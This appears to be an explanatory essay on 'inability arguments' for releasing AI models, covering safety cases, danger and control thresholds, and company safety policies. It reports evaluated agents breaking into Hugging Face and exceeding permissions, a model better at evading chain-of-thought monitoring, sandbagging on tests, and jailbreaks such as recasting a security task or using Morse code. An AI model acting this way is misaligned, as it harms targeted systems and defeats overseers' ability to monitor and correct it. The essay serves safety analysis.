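# Releasing an AI model because it is too weak to be dangerous

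## Capability, control and the ways a model is released

An inability argument is a case for releasing an AI model because it is too weak to cause severe harm, even if it or its users tried. AI companies relied on such arguments for years, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* recounts. These arguments matter most when a developer can build a more capable model than it can reliably keep within authorised bounds. This difference is called the capability-controllability gap. A company facing it can still sell a weaker model if that model's weakness makes it safe. Whether weakness makes a model safe depends a good deal on how developers build, test and release their models.

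### How developers build a model

These models are neural networks, programs in which many layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another through connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored as a very large set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

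In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its usual score is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that in fact came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one quarter would score about 1.39.

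Developers then train the network further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it chosen examples of the work they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, judging them by people's preferences or, in mathematics and code, by an automatic check. They also build a harness around the trained model. This software gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can work as an agent and pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge, further training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

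In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes most of a model's intelligence to pretraining, the first stage, and regards the other methods as mostly ways of harnessing it. His chart of OpenAI's models complicates this a little. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages. The chart may mislead, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the models and measured them on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Still, GPT-5.2 could do a great deal that GPT-4 could not. If even half of that improvement came from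 later training and better harnesses, a developer who tests a model once, in one harness, has measured only what it can do with that harness and its current training.

### Capability, propensity and controllability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a model's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, and its propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real use, with ordinary prompts and safety mechanisms in place. Controllability is a separate question of whether the developer can keep the model within authorised bounds. It depends partly on the model and partly on its surroundings, such as the isolation of the computers it runs on, the monitoring of its actions and the means of stopping it.

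A more capable model can be less prone to overstep its permissions, as a test from 2026 shows. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, overstepped in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. These figures measure propensity. Astra is the more capable of the two at cybersecurity, so inability cannot explain its 0%, and Sol's 48% doesn't show how often the safeguards would have stopped it. OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself while launching Astra.

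Models' propensities do not necessarily improve as the models get stronger. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality and a safety score based on how often they took harmful options in simulated tasks, though the models it compared are now old. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Control can also get harder as ability grows. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

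### Misuse and misaligned action

Severe harm can come from misuse, in which a person sets out to cause it and uses the model as a tool. The standard examples are help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Severe harm can also come from misaligned action, in which the model does something harmful that nobody asked for during otherwise legitimate work, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-6.2 to address both.

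Misuse and misaligned action require different defences. Against misuse, a developer chooses whom to serve and trains the model to refuse certain requests, but people disguise what they want. The trade publication Techzine reports that in 2026 Amazon got round the restrictions on Fable 5, a safeguarded version of Anthropic's Mythos class of models, by recasting a security exercise as a request to fix code. Techzine thinks the bypass was minor, since weaker models could find the same security holes. Screening customers does little against misaligned action, because an agent can overstep while working for an honest customer, or inside the developer's own company before any customer has seen it. To prevent misaligned action, the developer relies on the model's propensities, monitoring and containment.

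If a developer can establish that a model is too weak to carry out an attack, that weakness protects against both people using the model for an attack and the model starting one itself.

### How developers test for dangerous capability

Before release, developers and outside testers test whether a model can do dangerous things. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers; red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand; and uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that companies worry most often about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has chapters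 on all three and a separate one on internal use.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, is a small example of the practice. Its testers gave the model three exams, in virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. On the virology exam, human experts scored 22.0%, the openly available gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, and the Code World Model scored about the same as the experts. The report treats propensities separately and includes only one assessment of them, for honesty. The imbalance is understandable, because a virology exam has an answer key and there is nothing comparable for how an agent will behave in a stranger's computer system. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the common shortcut of describing a scenario to the model, asking what it would do and treating the reply as evidence of how it behaves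 in real use.

Capability means performance under ideal conditions, so a low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers tried hard to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than benchmarks.

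### Forms of release

A decision to release a model is easier to defend if the company can reverse it, and some forms of release are much easier to reverse than others.

Internal deployment is the easiest to undo. Only the company's own staff use the model, so the company can restrict it or switch it off without breaking a promise to anyone. Internal deployment can still cause harm. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack. It also stays reversible only as long as the weights stay inside the company, and eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include measures against weight theft.

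A company can next give a limited group of partners access on terms it sets. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. Access to the same model can also vary between users. OpenAI planned to give only a small, separately approved group a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

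In a hosted service, the public can use the model, but the weights remain on servers under the company's control. The company can filter and record requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks in 2026 after the US government responded to Amazon's discovery with an export restriction, and then Anthropic prepared to bring it back. However, a company cannot take back the outputs users have already collected. Developers can train another model on those outputs to give it some of the original model's ability, a process called distillation. Techzine mentions an allegation that Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit accounts to distil Anthropic's Claude.

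Nobody can undo a release of open weights, because anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. Training a model to refuse requests therefore offers little protection against a determined user, who can train the refusals out again. To show that open weights are safe against misuse, a developer has to rely heavily on what the model cannot do.

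### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the first safety policies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misinformation. It released a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not take back a version once its weights were public, but it could look for signs of abuse before deciding whether to release the next one. Techzine now calls it laughable to think of GPT-2 as more than a toy. That is a fair description of the model, but it is easier to make after the release than it was before.

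Four years later, concern had shifted from what people might write with a model to what a model might do itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could replicate autonomously by copying itself to new machines, acquiring money and computing power, and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that the model was ineffective at this. This was an early, rough inability argument about misaligned action. The testers worked with early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version, which the testers never had, was better in some of the relevant respects.

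Companies then began to write such judgements into standing rules. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Sixteen companies promised to adopt such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities in testing.

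### The position in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. OpenAI has a stronger model internally. Pachocki's chart, published the same month, shows that this model has a better pretraining score than GPT-6.2. The score doesn't measure the effects of further training, so how much stronger the internal model is in practice remains unknown. Anthropic has published no comparable figures.

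Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. Anonymous testimony deserves some caution, but there is public evidence that such models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

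The models on sale are weaker than these but still far from weak. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. For cybersecurity harms, the company therefore has to justify the release by its safeguards. It can argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous only for harms the model still cannot cause.

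## The argument and its premises

The inability argument deals with one harm at a time. For a given severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, it has three premises:

1. A model can cause this harm, or help someone to cause it, only if its capability reaches a certain level, the danger threshold.
2. This model is below the danger threshold.
3. The model will stay below the danger threshold for as long as anyone can use it.

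It follows that releasing the model is safe with respect to this harm, regardless of the model's goals or its users' intentions. A developer has to make the argument separately for each severe harm it is worried about, because a model that is weak at virology may still be very good at breaking into computers.

Developers can set out such an argument in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In its sketch for an AI model, the objective is that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. Readers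 of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. So a developer can't establish premise 2 just by reporting that nobody has seen the model do anything dangerous.

Showing that the model is below a capability threshold in the company's safety policy is also not enough. The company may have set that threshold at the wrong level, so, as Buhl and colleagues point out, a safety case also has to explain why models below it are safe enough.

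Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard premise 1 is to establish. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites severe harms that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases someone had access to a sensitive system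 and the ordinary checks failed.

Only the CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the reviewers' financial standard for severe harm, a loss above $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, and a saboteur might have had more to hide. Still, the danger threshold depends on the easiest route to the harm, and DeepMind may have set it too high by assuming a harder one. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends starting from the easiest routes because a model that can't manage those will very likely fail at the harder ones. This works only if the developer has found the easiest routes.

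Premise 3 is that the window of safety lasts at least as long as the model is in use. This window is the period in which the model stays below the danger threshold, even with the improvements people make to it after release. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of better prompting and better surrounding software, and for some further training. Once users exceed these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

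### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could give that a model is safe into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In the paper's example, a diamond may be safe from a robber because he is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company says the diamond is safe (deference). For an AI model, a control argument relies on restrictions such as monitoring or isolated computers, a trustworthiness argument on the model behaving well even where it could do harm, and a deference argument on the word of another AI system whose judgement people have good reason to trust.

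An inability argument has to hold with every restriction on the model removed. Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to imagine that the model's weights are public and to have a red team work out how someone could use it to cause the harm. The red team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous steps. If the model can't do the proxy tasks even after training on them, it probably can't carry out the real plans. This inference assumes that the red team is about as good at finding such plans as the users and the model are.

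*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does not clearly separate inability from refusal. Its examples of what it calls an intrinsic argument include both the claim that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and the claim that safety training makes the system refuse. These claims are very different, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know how. Refusal is a safeguard, so a developer who relies on it is relying on the model's behavior rather than on its inability to cause harm.

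The main attraction of an inability argument is that it does not depend on the motives of the model or its users. To show that a capable model is trustworthy, a developer would have to show that it will keep behaving well in untested situations, including ones in which it has a real opportunity to do harm. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental advances in research. The developer doesn't need those advances if the model is too weak to do harm even if it tried.

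A model's motives can still affect its test scores, because it might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its real ability. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for offering no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not sandbagging. The conclusion holds whatever the model's motives are, but a developer can be confident of premise 2 only if the testers can bring out abilities that the model is hiding.

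Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong in practicality, because developers can already run the tests, and as potentially strong enough to justify a release on their own. They rate the arguments as weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. They therefore expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually perhaps on deference. In 2024 they wrote that the systems of the time seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting.

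### Control and danger on one scale

A simple example shows when the inability argument makes a difference. Suppose a single number measures capability. Let K be the capability of the strongest model a developer can reliably keep within authorised bounds, whether by restricting it or by training it to behave. Let T be the danger threshold for some severe harm. If the strongest model the developer can build is at 8 and K is 4, the capability-controllability gap is 8 − 4 = 4. Let T be 6, and consider three models the developer might release.

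| Capability of the model | Can the developer control it? (K = 4) | Is it too weak to cause the harm? (T = 6) | Is release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes, because of its weakness |
| 7 | No | No | No |

The model at 3 is safe on both counts. The model at 5 may ignore instructions or exceed its permissions, but it can't cause the harm in question. The developer should hold back the model at 7, because it is strong enough to cause the harm and nobody can reliably stop it.

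In general, a model with capability *c* is safe to release if *c* is no higher than K or if *c* is below T. The limit on safe release is therefore the larger of K and T. Without the inability argument the limit would be K, so the argument raises it by T − K, here from 4 to 6. The developer needs the argument only for models above 4 and below 6, because control already justifies releasing anything up to 4, and premise 2 is false from 6 upwards.

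Now suppose that better methods of control raise K to 7 while T stays at 6. A model at 5 is still too weak to cause the harm, but the developer can also control it. Only control could justify releasing a model at 6.5, so no release depends on inability any longer. If K instead falls to 2, the developer has to rely on inability for models between 2 and 6, and the limit on safe release stays at 6. Building stronger models doesn't raise that limit. If the developer's best model goes from 8 to 10 while K stays at 4, the gap between that model and K grows from 4 to 6, but nothing new becomes safe to release.

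It may be difficult to keep raising K. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that control arguments, like inability arguments, work only below some level of capability. Testers estimate what a restricted model could do by trying to defeat its restrictions. Once a model is about as capable as a human expert, it is hard to be sure the model wouldn't find a way around them that the testers had missed. Past that point, developers can keep raising K only if they learn how to show that a model is trustworthy.

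The single scale is a simplification. T differs from one harm to another, and K depends on the form of release. Clymer and colleagues note that a control argument assumes the developer keeps the weights secure. If the developer publishes the weights, K drops to roughly zero, and even the model at 3 is safe only because it is weak. The model at 5 is harmless only with respect to the severe harm that T refers to, and could still delete a customer's files.

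### Releasing the weaker of two models

The safety of a weaker model depends on where it stands in relation to K and T. A developer with a large gap may instead argue by comparison, saying that it is releasing the weaker model because it cannot control the stronger one. The developer has been cautious about the stronger model, but its failure to control that model shows only that the model is above K. The comparison does not establish where the weaker model stands.

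If K is still 4 and T is still 6, and the stronger model is at 8, the developer could truthfully make the same statement about a weaker model at 3, 5 or 7. Releasing the model at 3 or 5 would be safe, but releasing the one at 7 would give the public an uncontrolled and dangerous system. If *s* is the capability of the stronger model and *c* that of the weaker, the developer knows that *s* > K and *c* < *s*, which implies neither *c* ≤ K nor *c* < T.

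The failure to control the stronger model is no evidence that the weaker one is below T. If anything, it should make people a little more worried about the weaker model, because it shows that the developer's methods of control stop working somewhere below 8, which may be below the weaker model too. If the developer also found that the stronger model could cause the harm, then T is at most 8, so the danger threshold can't be far above both models.

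The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that releasing the weaker model is probably less dangerous than releasing the stronger one, but the developer could also release neither.

Comparisons have a legitimate place in safety cases. Buhl and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a common objective is for the car to be at least as safe as a human driver. This seems reasonable because society already tolerates the risk from human drivers. Nobody has agreed to tolerate the risk from a model that its own developer won't release, so being safer than that model is a weak reason to release another.

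To repair the argument, the developer has to show either that the weaker model is below T and will stay there, or that the developer can control it. For cyberattacks, OpenAI had to do the second with GPT-6.2 Astra. Once a developer has adequately shown either one, it no longer needs to mention the stronger model.

### Inability as part of a larger case

AISI considers an inability argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. It thinks confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger protection. It then matters more whether the tests capture the real dangerous ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging.

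In the example with K at 4 and T at 6, such doubts can quickly narrow the range in which inability makes a difference. If the developer could be wrong by 1 about how far a model is from the danger threshold, it should not rely on inability for any model that it measures at 5 or above, so the range shrinks from two points to one. If the developer could be wrong by 2, the range disappears. This is a commercial problem because a company most wants to sell the strongest models it can justify, and those are the ones closest to T.

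AISI thinks inability still has a role in the safety case at this point. For a more capable model, a developer might argue that safeguards prevent people from misusing it, but would still have to show that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally by itself. That may well be true of a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, since helping an expert with one difficult step of an attack takes less ability than planning and carrying out the whole attack alone. For models that are more capable still, AISI is working on safety cases that allow for a model trying to defeat its own safeguards. Some of the reasoning about inability applies even there. Clymer and colleagues construct a control argument with the same steps as an inability argument, but use it to argue that the model cannot get round its restrictions.

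Buhl and colleagues also expect early safety cases to rest mainly on inability, and later ones to rely on it less. They worry about the later cases because developers have fairly well-established, though flawed, ways of testing for dangerous abilities, but much less idea of how to gather evidence for control or trustworthiness. By the time developers have to depend on arguments from control or trustworthiness, models will be more dangerous and mistakes will do more harm.

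### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who write safety cases for a living, make a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs about the decision to deploy a finished model. Developers then end up calling a model safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they did not crash in testing.

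They also criticise AISI's template, which covers cyberattacks, for using test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, without an argument to connect the two. They fear the result will be "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already assumed. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, said in a speech that the Nimrod safety case had produced a great deal of paperwork stating that the aircraft was safe, but had missed obvious risks.

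Logically, inability arguments are less exposed to this objection than other safety cases. Their premises don't refer to how the developer built the model, because a model that can't cause harm can't do so however it was trained. But developers can't observe inability directly. They infer it from failed tests, and knowing the model's history would make that inference much stronger. If a developer had removed material about biological weapons from the training data, there would be a reason to expect low scores on that subject, which would make them more convincing than low scores nobody could explain. Feakins and colleagues include changes to pretraining among the things a safety case should cover.

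Nobody seems to have replied to the critique directly, although some of the work it criticises had already conceded part of the point. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document, which a developer should start during design and update after release. AISI describes its template as a proof of concept and says a full safety case would also have to argue that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some discussion of this kind but find it too brief.

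A little evidence also suggests that starting earlier would make a difference. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a safety case for a robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. Trying to justify the decision led them to change the decision and the system's design as well as the argument. The company was fictional, so it remains to be seen whether a real developer with a release date to meet would do the same.

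Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies should publish safety cases as their main account of risk. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that they instead publish risk reports, which would bring together the evidence about current and near-future dangers. He expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly lead developers to write bad ones, and would make their employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He would still want a developer to admit when it can no longer argue convincingly that its models are safe. For arguments based on inability, that would be when a model is too close to the danger threshold for anyone to be confident which side it is on.

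## Where the line of danger is drawn

The first premise of the inability argument is that a model can cause severe harm only once it reaches a danger threshold. Nobody has found such a threshold by watching a model cross it. Companies estimate where it lies and use the estimate to set a policy threshold, the capability threshold in their safety rules. The accuracy of the estimate hardly mattered while models were far below any plausible estimate. OpenAI wrote in the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon.

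### From a feared harm to a policy threshold

OpenAI applies five tests to the danger a type of capability creates. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe enough, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, three areas passed all five tests: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

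OpenAI writes a threat model for each area, describing who might cause the harm and how. In one, a person with basic technical training makes a known pathogen with a model's help. OpenAI turns this into a threshold, called High, which a model reaches if it would help such a person meaningfully more than unlimited use of 2021 tools would. The company tests the model on proxy tasks, such as questions about fixing laboratory problems, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject.

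A test score therefore stands in for the policy threshold, which stands in for the danger threshold. Suppose again that the danger threshold is at 6. If the company sets its policy threshold at 5, every model below it is too weak to cause the harm, but the company is stricter than it had to be with models between 5 and 6. If it sets the threshold at 7, a model at 6.5 will pass even though it could cause the harm. The company doesn't know where the danger threshold is, so it can't easily tell which mistake it has made.

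The threshold also depends on what the company counts as severe. A loss of $5 billion is far below OpenAI's standard, but would count as catastrophic under the definition suggested in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts at billions of dollars. OpenAI itself may use two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties, acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

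Google DeepMind's method is closest to the first premise. As METR quotes it, DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. If DeepMind has found all the paths, that level is the danger threshold. But it can miss some, as Barrett and colleagues argued when they listed severe harms that required no stealth.

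### How three companies word their thresholds

The companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind wording in the table comes from the policies in force in December 2025.

| Level | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
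| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining such weapons and deploying them |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially better weapons development, for example through new designs |
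| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached CB-2. A model below a company's upper threshold can still be dangerous when some people use it.

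OpenAI's wording also leaves a gap. A model that helps a trained expert make a *known* pathogen may reach neither level, because High is about novices and Critical is about new threats or a model working alone. OpenAI used to have a medium level, and METR notes that two OpenAI models reached it by helping experts plan known biological threats. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in 2025 because it made no practical use of them. Microsoft still has a medium level for this case.

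The thresholds also depend on what the companies compare a model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed. If a company compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every release would raise the baseline for the next one. Ten models could then each add a little danger without any of them crossing the threshold, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

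OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's model would still be over the threshold, but the safeguards required for it would be less strict.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Whoever applies the rule has a lot of discretion over what "reasonably", "many" and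 "hardened" mean.

Under the 2025 policy, a High model needed adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical. A critique of that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

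On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the policy eleven days later. OpenAI was therefore still deciding what crossing the threshold should mean when it already had a model that might have crossed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

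OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI now isolates model-written code more strictly and requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

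By November OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, and a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says the company should train its frontier models without live internet access.

These rules make it less important to know exactly where the danger threshold is. To start monitoring a model, OpenAI only has to decide whether it is as capable as Sol, not whether it could cause a catastrophe. A model also needs a review whenever OpenAI gives it wider access, whatever its test scores. The Critical level still matters, because OpenAI applied its strictest isolation to Astra once it thought the model might have reached that level.

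### Safety by being behind the frontier

METR's draft template, meant for companies whose models are well behind the best, is the purest form of the inability argument. A company using it would treat a model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if three conditions hold. The model must score below the frontier of early 2024 on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must score substantially below both that frontier and human experts on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. And the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

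METR leaves the passing scores blank but gives some results for comparison. On a test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its GPT-4o 57.4%. If a developer set its limit at 40%, for example, a model that scored 30% would pass that part of the assessment without anyone having to work out how it might contribute to a weapon.

The template requires a model to be behind the frontier of early 2024, so the limit stays fixed. If the models of that time were below the danger threshold, then a model that is weaker in every relevant way is below it too. If the template used the current frontier instead, the limit would rise every time a competitor released something better, even if the danger threshold stayed where it was. That would repeat the faulty comparison of calling a model safe because a stronger one exists.

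There is some evidence that the models METR uses for comparison were too weak to pose severe risks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose such risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. The claim about models without safeguards is essential because companies offered most of METR's comparison models as hosted services, and a lack of serious incidents under those conditions would be weaker evidence about an equally capable model with open weights. OpenAI's claim avoids this problem, but it rests on the company's tests of its own models.

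METR calls simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy for dangerous abilities. A model could be poor at mathematics and general knowledge but unusually good at one dangerous task, which is presumably why the template excludes models specially trained on biological data. If a model fails any of the three conditions, its developer has to test directly for dangerous abilities. The template is therefore reasonable for a company far behind the leaders, but it can't help the leaders, because they have no older, stronger model to compare theirs with.

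### Danger that rises by degrees

Danger may increase gradually with a model's capability, whereas the inability argument assumes that it begins at a certain level. Suppose 1,000 people in the world could make a certain weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year. The expected rate is then 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. That rate rises with each additional person who can make the weapon, reaching one attack every 91 years if a model raises the number to 1,100 and one every ten years if it raises the number to 10,000.

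*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. Experts, criminal groups and states already have different parts of the ladder, such as money, materials, laboratories and skill, and a model adds some of the missing rungs. The same model may get a well-equipped laboratory to the gate but leave a novice far below it, so the danger threshold is different for each kind of attacker.

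Studies in biology show how much the physical steps between a model's advice and actual harm can matter. In one that CSIS describes, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. The results are compatible, since a good protocol doesn't give someone the manual skill to carry it out. Experts can get further. In 2026 researchers used specially trained models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 working viruses. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, so a model can do much more of the work by itself.

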